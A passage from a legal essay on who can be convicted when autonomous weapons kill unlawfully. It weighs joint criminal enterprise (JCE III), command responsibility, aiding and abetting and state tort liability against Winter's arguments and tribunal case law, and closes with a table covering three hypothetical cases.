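The answer can also depend on how many uses one counts. Suppose the rate estimated from tests is one unlawful attack in every 10,000 releases. Over 10,000 releases, the chance of at least one such attack is about 63%. The foreseeability standard concerns what might happen as the common purpose is carried out, and according to a 2015 appeal ruling collected by the IRMCT, it contains no express time frame (*Popović*, para. 1696). A developer who supports a long criminal campaign might therefore foresee a violation at some point. But an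 operator who releases the weapon once, at odds of one in 10,000, is hardly reckless, so there would be no spin-off crime even though the developer had foreseen the killing.

### Who answers for a known defect

Sparrow holds that a manufacturer who discloses a defect passes the responsibility to the user. But in Winter's scheme, a developer's knowledge of the defect helps to convict them (pp. 77–78).

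These positions conflict only if there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, and criminal law can convict both the developer and the operator in full. Under JCE III, a warning may even make it easier to convict the developer, because an operator who ignores it is reckless and so commits the spin-off crime on which the developer's liability depends. If the developer gives no warning, the operator may be innocent, in which case the developer is not liable either.

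That gives developers a reason to keep defects out of their reports, or not to look for them. The danger is small if courts insist on a criminal purpose, because an honest tester in a lawful weapons programme would then not be liable under JCE III. It would be serious if courts followed Winter's example at page 80 and convicted a developer after a lawful operation went wrong. Armies depend on testers to report unsafe weapons, and those reports would then be evidence against the testers who wrote them.

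### The charge of guilt by association

Daniele Amoroso and Benedetta Giordano object to JCE III more generally. In *Who Is to Blame for Autonomous Weapons Systems' Misdoings?* (2019), they call its mental element "very close to a criterion of 'guilt by association'" (quoted in Winter, p. 75). They point out that accepting a risk of civilian casualties is not unlawful in itself, since the principle of proportionality allows attacks that are likely to kill some civilians. They also object that a developer could be guilty without physically taking part in the crime or doing anything unlawful (p. 80).

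Winter replies that awareness of the risk is only one of five criteria, and that the others, especially the common purpose, help to establish blame. This is a good answer so long as the purpose is criminal. The requirement that the accused foresee a crime, and not merely civilian deaths, also supports it.

Winter adds that the awareness criterion would spare many developers (p. 77). It protects the navigation programmer but does little for developers who work on targeting, who must rely almost entirely on the first criterion for protection.

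Winter's remaining reply is that the law is too weak in practice, since the ICC had secured only ten convictions at the time of writing, and that restricting liability to people who commit the crime directly would reopen the accountability gap (pp. 75, 80). But a shortage of convictions is a reason to investigate more cases rather than to lower the requirements for conviction. It also doesn't show that the mental element prevented convictions, since Bo attributes the scarcity of prosecutions partly to a lack of political will.

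Mohamed Badar, another critic, finds it perverse that people who aid a crime can be harder to convict than people charged under JCE III, who need only have been aware of a risk. Winter answers with the comparison between murder and driving offences, arguing that a lower mental threshold suits a less serious charge because the punishment is lighter (pp. 74–75). This gets the ICTY's law wrong, because under JCE III the court convicts the accused of committing the spin-off crime itself, such as murder. In the *Martić* appeal (2008, IRMCT collection), the defence complained that the doctrine lowered the mental element without any formal reduction in sentence. The judges acknowledged that this might produce disparities and left trial judges to consider each person's part at sentencing (para. 84).

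The label can be as serious as genocide. In *Just Convict Everyone!*, Badar (2006) imagines three officials who agree to exterminate their government's opponents. One of them secretly also wants to destroy a religious group. Under JCE III, the other two may be guilty of genocide even if they didn't share that aim, provided genocide was a foreseeable result of the plan.

### Making the state pay

Crootof accepts that some killings by autonomous weapons will leave nobody to convict, and looks for a remedy outside criminal law. In one example, an armed robot vessel patrolling a stretch of sea sinks a cruise ship. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, there is no war criminal. Crootof proposes that the state should be liable for a "war tort", a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which it would owe compensation.

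Crootof's model is accident law. The machines of the Industrial Revolution injured many people by accident, and courts developed rules on compensation without banning the machines. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons are similarly too useful to prohibit, and may prove more humane than soldiers. Crootof argues for strict liability, under which the state would pay without anyone having to prove fault, so the families in Case B would not need to find out which programmer had overlooked stretchers.

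Existing law offers victims little. The ICC can order reparations, but only against a person it has convicted. States are in principle responsible for their violations, but the procedures for making them pay are poorly developed, and Crootof concedes that states have shown little interest in improving those procedures. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on compensation for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

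Compensation would also not fully satisfy Sparrow, who thinks the families are entitled to have a person answer for the decision to kill. A rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense. But Crootof's proposal covers Case B, which JCE III cannot, and still lets prosecutors pursue the reckless operator in Case C and the criminal plan in Case A.

### Where a court might accept JCE III

A prosecutor with a case like Case A would still need a court that recognises joint criminal enterprise. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) and Rwanda both recognised it. In *Stakić*, the ICTY appeals judges called the doctrine "firmly established in customary international law", the unwritten law that binds states through their general practice. In *Karemera* (2006), the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges applied JCE III even to enterprises of "vast scope".

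Badar quotes Per-Johan Lindholm, an ICTY trial judge who in 2003 dissociated himself from the whole doctrine of joint criminal enterprise and wrote that it had "caused confusion and a waste of time".

Winter acknowledges the dispute (p. 61) but also cites the 1998 treaty on terrorist bombings as containing the doctrine. The treaty covers people who contribute to a group's common purpose, but only if they aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that it intends to commit the offence. Foreseeing a further crime is not enough, so the treaty supports shared liability in general but not JCE III.

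The UN-backed tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia rejected JCE III in 2010. Its pre-trial judges went back to the post-war trials on which the ICTY had relied, including the trial over the airmen killed in Essen. They found that, without reasoned judgments, nobody could be certain why those courts had convicted. They accepted the other two categories of JCE but held that JCE III had not been part of customary law in 1975–1979, when the crimes took place. The trial judges agreed the following year. The judges ruled only on the law of the 1970s, but their criticism also undermines the reasoning in *Tadić*.

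English law had a similar rule, under which someone who joined in one crime was also guilty of an accomplice's further crime if they had foreseen that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court abolished the rule in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that the courts had taken a wrong turn in the 1980s. A jury may now treat foresight as evidence of intent, but not as a substitute for it. The decision does not bind international judges. Winter does not discuss it, but it matters to his example of a BAE Systems employee on secondment to the Ministry of Defence, who might well be tried in an English court.

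The most recent major judgment on joint criminal enterprise comes from the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, which has international judges and tries crimes connected with the Kosovo conflict. On 16 September 2026 it convicted the former president Hashim Thaçi and three other former leaders of the Kosovo Liberation Army of war crimes, including the murder of 96 people. According to the court's *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026), each of the four had contributed significantly to a common criminal purpose of targeting perceived opponents.

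The judges described that purpose as including the killing of opponents if necessary. Murders within the plan belong to the basic form of JCE, so the convictions are better evidence that courts still apply JCE than that they still apply JCE III. Idrizi reported in *What Comes Next After the Conviction Of Kosovo's Former President?* that the four men were preparing to challenge their convictions. Trampe and Stephan (2026), in *Flawed, but Forward*, criticise the judgment's "expansive interpretation of joint criminal enterprise" and hope that the appeal will correct its flaws.

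None of these courts is likely to try a weapons developer. The two UN tribunals have closed, and the Kosovo court can try only crimes from 1998 to 2000. The ICC is permanent, but it can convict someone of contributing to a group's crime only if they meant to further the group's criminal activity or knew that the group intended the crime. To use JCE III against a developer, a prosecutor would therefore need a new tribunal whose judges accept it or a national court with a similar rule.

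## Command responsibility and other routes to conviction

Command responsibility makes superiors guilty when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It is better established than JCE III. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC) includes it, as did the statutes of the UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) and Rwanda.

The prosecution must prove that a subordinate committed a crime and that the superior had effective control over that subordinate. It must also prove that the superior knew or had reason to know of the crime and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Suppose a colonel reads that their own soldiers have shot prisoners, and does nothing. If the soldiers shoot more prisoners the following week, the colonel may be guilty of those murders without having ordered or wanted them.

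Effective control means the practical ability to stop or punish the crime, whatever the superior's formal rank. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro lists signs of effective control that ICC judges have looked for, such as the power to give orders that people obey, discipline fighters and withdraw them from battle.

The knowledge required for command responsibility depends on the court and the type of superior. Under ICTY law, as Human Rights Watch explains, a commander had to have information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The ICC asks whether a military commander "should have known" of the crime. It holds civilian superiors, such as managers in an arms company, responsible only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to it.

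### Four objections to treating a machine as a subordinate

Human Rights Watch doubts that command responsibility could work if the subordinate were a machine. Its main objection is that a machine cannot form the mental element of a crime, so it cannot commit a crime for which the commander would be responsible.

The organisation also doubts that commanders would know enough to be held responsible. They would learn of an attack in advance only if the weapon reported its choice of target, and if a person could review and veto every choice, the weapon would not be fully autonomous. Past mistakes might serve as a warning, but if one machine mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it is unclear whether the warning would apply to that machine alone or to every machine with the same software.

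The remaining objections are that nobody can punish a machine and that a weapon that acts faster than people can may leave no time to prevent an attack. Communications may also fail, leaving the commander without effective control while the weapon is operating.

Under existing law, command responsibility fails if no subordinate has committed a crime, but the other objections are weaker. Copies of the same software share the same defects, so one machine's failure is better evidence of how other machines will behave than one soldier's crime is of how other soldiers will. A commander who cannot stop an attack in progress may still have been able to prevent it by not deploying the weapon.

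### Digital subordinates

Michael Scharf and Isabelle Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". They discuss Israel's Lavender and a similar system, Gospel, not weapons that attack on their own. Commanders would have to "train" such a system by ensuring it was properly designed, tested and updated. They would also have to monitor it and intervene when it went wrong. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the system.

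Scharf and Bazzy also count developers, procurement officers and operators as de facto commanders of different layers of the system. This view is tempting in a case like Lavender, which scored Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to Hamas operatives and marked those above a shifting threshold as targets. According to press reports, it initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong up to 10% of the time. Whoever chose the data and the threshold influenced thousands of decisions before an officer saw any names.

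A programmer who sets a threshold influences the officer but does not command the officer in the legal sense, because the programmer cannot give the officer orders or impose discipline for a bad strike. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal also does not answer Human Rights Watch's main objection. They agree that AI has no intent, so the AI they treat as a subordinate commits no crime.

Proposals to treat software as a subordinate rely on judges to adapt the existing rules without a new treaty. Under the ICC's statute, however, judges must construe the definitions of crimes strictly and may not extend them by analogy. Even if that rule does not directly govern command responsibility, calling software a subordinate goes against its spirit. The result would also be odd, because a developer could be guilty through negligence when the operator who released the weapon could not.

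### What remains of command responsibility

Spadaro rejects the analogy between weapons and subordinates. The legal scholars Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued that commanders control autonomous weapons much as they control soldiers, because they can withdraw the weapons, replace them or confine them to an area. Spadaro replies that commanders can do the same with any weapon they have.

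Buchan and Tsagourias also argued that the machine's act is enough. A superior may be liable even if the subordinate has an excuse, such as diminished mental capacity, so perhaps the subordinate does not need a guilty mind. Spadaro answers that excuses are exceptional, whereas no machine can have a guilty mind.

The doctrine still applies between people, so if an operator commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon, the operator's commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. Spadaro thinks this gives commanders reason to train operators in how the system can fail and how to switch it off, to limit where and for how long they use it, and to get reports on its attacks.

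The reports matter because the first unlawful attack may not make anyone guilty of a crime, as in Case B, where the weapon mistook surrendering soldiers' stretcher for a rocket launcher. But once the commander and operator know about the mistake, the commander may have to ground the weapon until programmers have fixed it. If it kills another group of surrendering soldiers in the same way, the commander and operator could both be guilty, at least under ICTY law, where recklessness is enough.

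A developer's superior can be liable too, but Spadaro notes that this requires the developer to be responsible for a war crime. The prosecution would therefore first need some other way to establish the developer's guilt.

### How this differs from JCE III

Command responsibility and JCE III both depend on a crime by someone else, who must be a subordinate under command responsibility and is usually another member of the group under JCE III. Neither doctrine can therefore support a conviction in Case B, where nobody commits a crime.

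Command responsibility holds people with authority liable for what they failed to do. Winter can apply JCE III to an ordinary programmer because it holds people liable for contributing to a criminal plan, even if they have no authority over anyone.

The mental requirements also differ. A commander can be guilty after ignoring warning signs, and at the ICC a military commander can be guilty even after missing what a careful commander would have noticed. JCE III requires the accused to have shared a criminal purpose and actually foreseen that the further crime was possible. If an operator keeps releasing a faulty weapon near crowded markets, always against lawful targets, an officer who hears about it and does nothing risks conviction, but the programmer would not be liable under JCE III, as in Case C.

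### Committing the crime directly

Winter considers and rejects three other ways to convict developers before turning to JCE III (pp. 56–58). The simplest is to show that the developer committed the crime personally, for example by altering the code so that the weapon mistakes civilians for combatants. Winter thinks that a developer would have no motive to do this and that colleagues would notice.

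Winter says that direct commission covers developers who program a weapon "intentionally or recklessly" to violate the law. The paper explains well why developers would not sabotage a weapon deliberately, but it does not explain why they would not be reckless, though its conclusion says that reckless programming is unlikely (p. 85). Yet the case for using JCE III assumes that people who work on targeting often know the dangers and carry on. If they are reckless enough for JCE III, their state of mind should not rule out direct commission where recklessness suffices.

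Causation is the harder problem, and Bo (2024) examines it in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* Under one test, programmers cause a harm if it would not have happened without their work, but this would catch almost everyone who helped to build the weapon. Bo would hold programmers responsible for risks that they could foresee and that it was their job to prevent. That might include a badly designed algorithm for recognising targets, but generally not data that someone else had mislabelled or an enemy's unexpected change of tactics.

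Civilian cases suggest that prosecutors may prefer to pursue the user. Bo describes a 2018 case in Arizona in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian. Safety investigators found failings by both the company and the safety driver. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the authorities dropped their criminal investigation of Uber.

Timing is another obstacle, because a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict and developers may finish their work years before one begins. Spadaro cites Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack's discussion of this problem in their 2014 article on developers' liability. Bo replies that programmers may update a weapon during a war, and that their earlier decisions continue to control what it does. McFarland and McCormack likewise think that developers may control a weapon's specific actions as well as its general range of behaviour.

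Bo accepts that direct commission still requires more than negligence. But it does not depend on the operator's guilt, so where recklessness is enough, a programmer who hid the stretcher problem in Case B could be convicted this way, though not under JCE III.

### Committing the crime through someone else

The ICC can also convict people who commit a crime through another person, even if that other person is innocent. Winter again objects that developers have no motive (p. 57). His objection is plausible for a country's own programmers but not for its enemies.

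Antonio Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it misclassifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets. The enemy does not notice and strikes civilian areas, as the specialist intended. A prosecutor could argue that the specialist committed the crime through the enemy's unwitting operators.

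The statute requires another person, so the weapon cannot fill that role. Coco cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta for the view that even the most advanced autonomous weapon is only a means of warfare. If so, the law needs no special theory of committing crimes through machines, since anyone who deliberately kills civilians with such a weapon commits the crime directly.

Coco argues that intent is fairly easy to prove when someone designs a system to commit a crime, but much harder when the harm was foreseeable but unwanted. Some scholars would say an army has the necessary knowledge if it uses a system in an environment the system wasn't trained for and where it predictably fails. A developer who knew about such a plan would be easier to convict than one who knew only that the system sometimes made mistakes.

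### Aiding and abetting

Aiding and abetting covers people who help someone else commit a crime. According to Winter (pp. 57–58), McFarland compares software developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B, the gas the Nazis used for mass murder. In 1946, a British military court sentenced the owner of a supply firm and his deputy to death for supplying the gas while knowing its purpose. It acquitted the firm's technician, who had no influence over the supply.

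Winter rejects the comparison because the ICTY wrote in *Tadić* (1999) that an aider's acts are "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime, and few programmers direct their work at a particular war crime.

Later judges disagreed about this requirement. In 2013, the ICTY appeals judges relied on it to acquit Momčilo Perišić, the former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, who had overseen military aid to the Bosnian Serb forces. Those forces were fighting a war as well as committing crimes, and the judges were not satisfied that he had directed the aid at the crimes. Later that year, the appeals judges of the Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected the requirement when they upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, the former president of Liberia.

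In January 2014, the ICTY appeals judges rejected it too, holding in *Šainović* that customary law requires only that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the helper knew it would assist. They confirmed this in 2015, when they overturned the acquittals of two Serbian security officials, Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, and ordered a retrial.

Winter, writing in 2021, mentions none of these later judgments. The omission weakens the claim that JCE III is needed, because the tribunal from which Winter takes JCE III had abandoned the rule against using aiding. Aiding also does not require a common criminal purpose. A programmer who learned that a unit was repeatedly releasing a faulty weapon into crowded markets, and kept updating its software, might be guilty of aiding even if every mission had a lawful target.

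Knowledge would still be hard to prove. Under ICTY law, an aider must know the essential elements of the crime, including the perpetrator's state of mind. The aider need not know exactly what the perpetrator will do, but must be aware that the perpetrator will probably commit one of several crimes. Most developers know only that someone might misuse their weapon one day.

### Aiding at the ICC

Winter's conclusion is easier to defend at the ICC, whose statute requires an aider to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier who knows about the crime but wants only to be paid may therefore escape liability.

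A separate provision covers people who contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Scharf and Bazzy think it could apply to developers, and rely on the 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had supplied weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro. They read the judgment as accepting conscious participation in violence with foreseeable results as a basis for liability. According to the Justice in Conflict blog post *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), however, the court refused to base liability on foreseeability or the acceptance of risk.

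The statute and the Katanga verdict both support Justice in Conflict. The provision requires more than foreseeing that the group might commit the crime. The judges acquitted Katanga of rape and sexual slavery, although attackers had committed both, because they were not satisfied that these crimes were part of the common purpose. JCE III covers crimes outside the common purpose, so this provision is not a substitute for it.

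### Whether aiding is the graver charge

Winter's reply to Badar, that aiding is the more serious charge and so should be harder to prove (p. 74), also conflicts with the ICTY's sentencing law. The tribunal's appeals judges held that aiding generally warrants a lower sentence than committing a crime jointly. In 2004, they found that Radislav Krstić had aided the genocide at Srebrenica but had not shared the intent to commit it, and reduced his sentence from 46 years to 35. They also reduced Mitar Vasiljević's sentence from 20 years to 15 after finding that he had aided murders rather than committed them through a JCE. Neither case directly compared aiding with JCE III, but JCE III also counts as committing the crime.

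Badar is therefore right about which charge is more serious, but JCE III is not always easier to prove, because it requires a shared criminal purpose and aiding does not. JCE III may be easier to use against a programmer who joined an expulsion, and aiding against a contractor who knowingly supplied the weapon without sharing the group's aims.

### The three cases under each doctrine

In Case A, an operator recklessly releases a weapon during an expulsion, and the weapon kills a family. The military programmer who adapted the software to help carry out the expulsion may have aided that crime. To convict the programmer of aiding the killings as well, the prosecution would have to prove that the programmer knew the operator would probably attack with such disregard for civilians.

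In Case C, an operator recklessly attacked a depot beside an open market. The programmer had reported the weapon's defect but did not know that this operator would ignore the report, so a conviction for aiding is unlikely.

The table applies ICTY law, as it stood after *Šainović*, to the killings in each case. The ICC would be stricter, partly because it might not find the operators guilty.

| | Operator's commander: command responsibility | Programmer: aiding and abetting | Programmer: JCE III |
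|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | Possible, if the commander had reason to know and failed to act | Possible, if the programmer knew such an attack was probable | Possible |
| Case B | No, because the operator committed no crime | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Case C | Possible, if the commander had reason to know and failed to act | Unlikely without knowledge of the operator's recklessness | No, because there was no criminal purpose |
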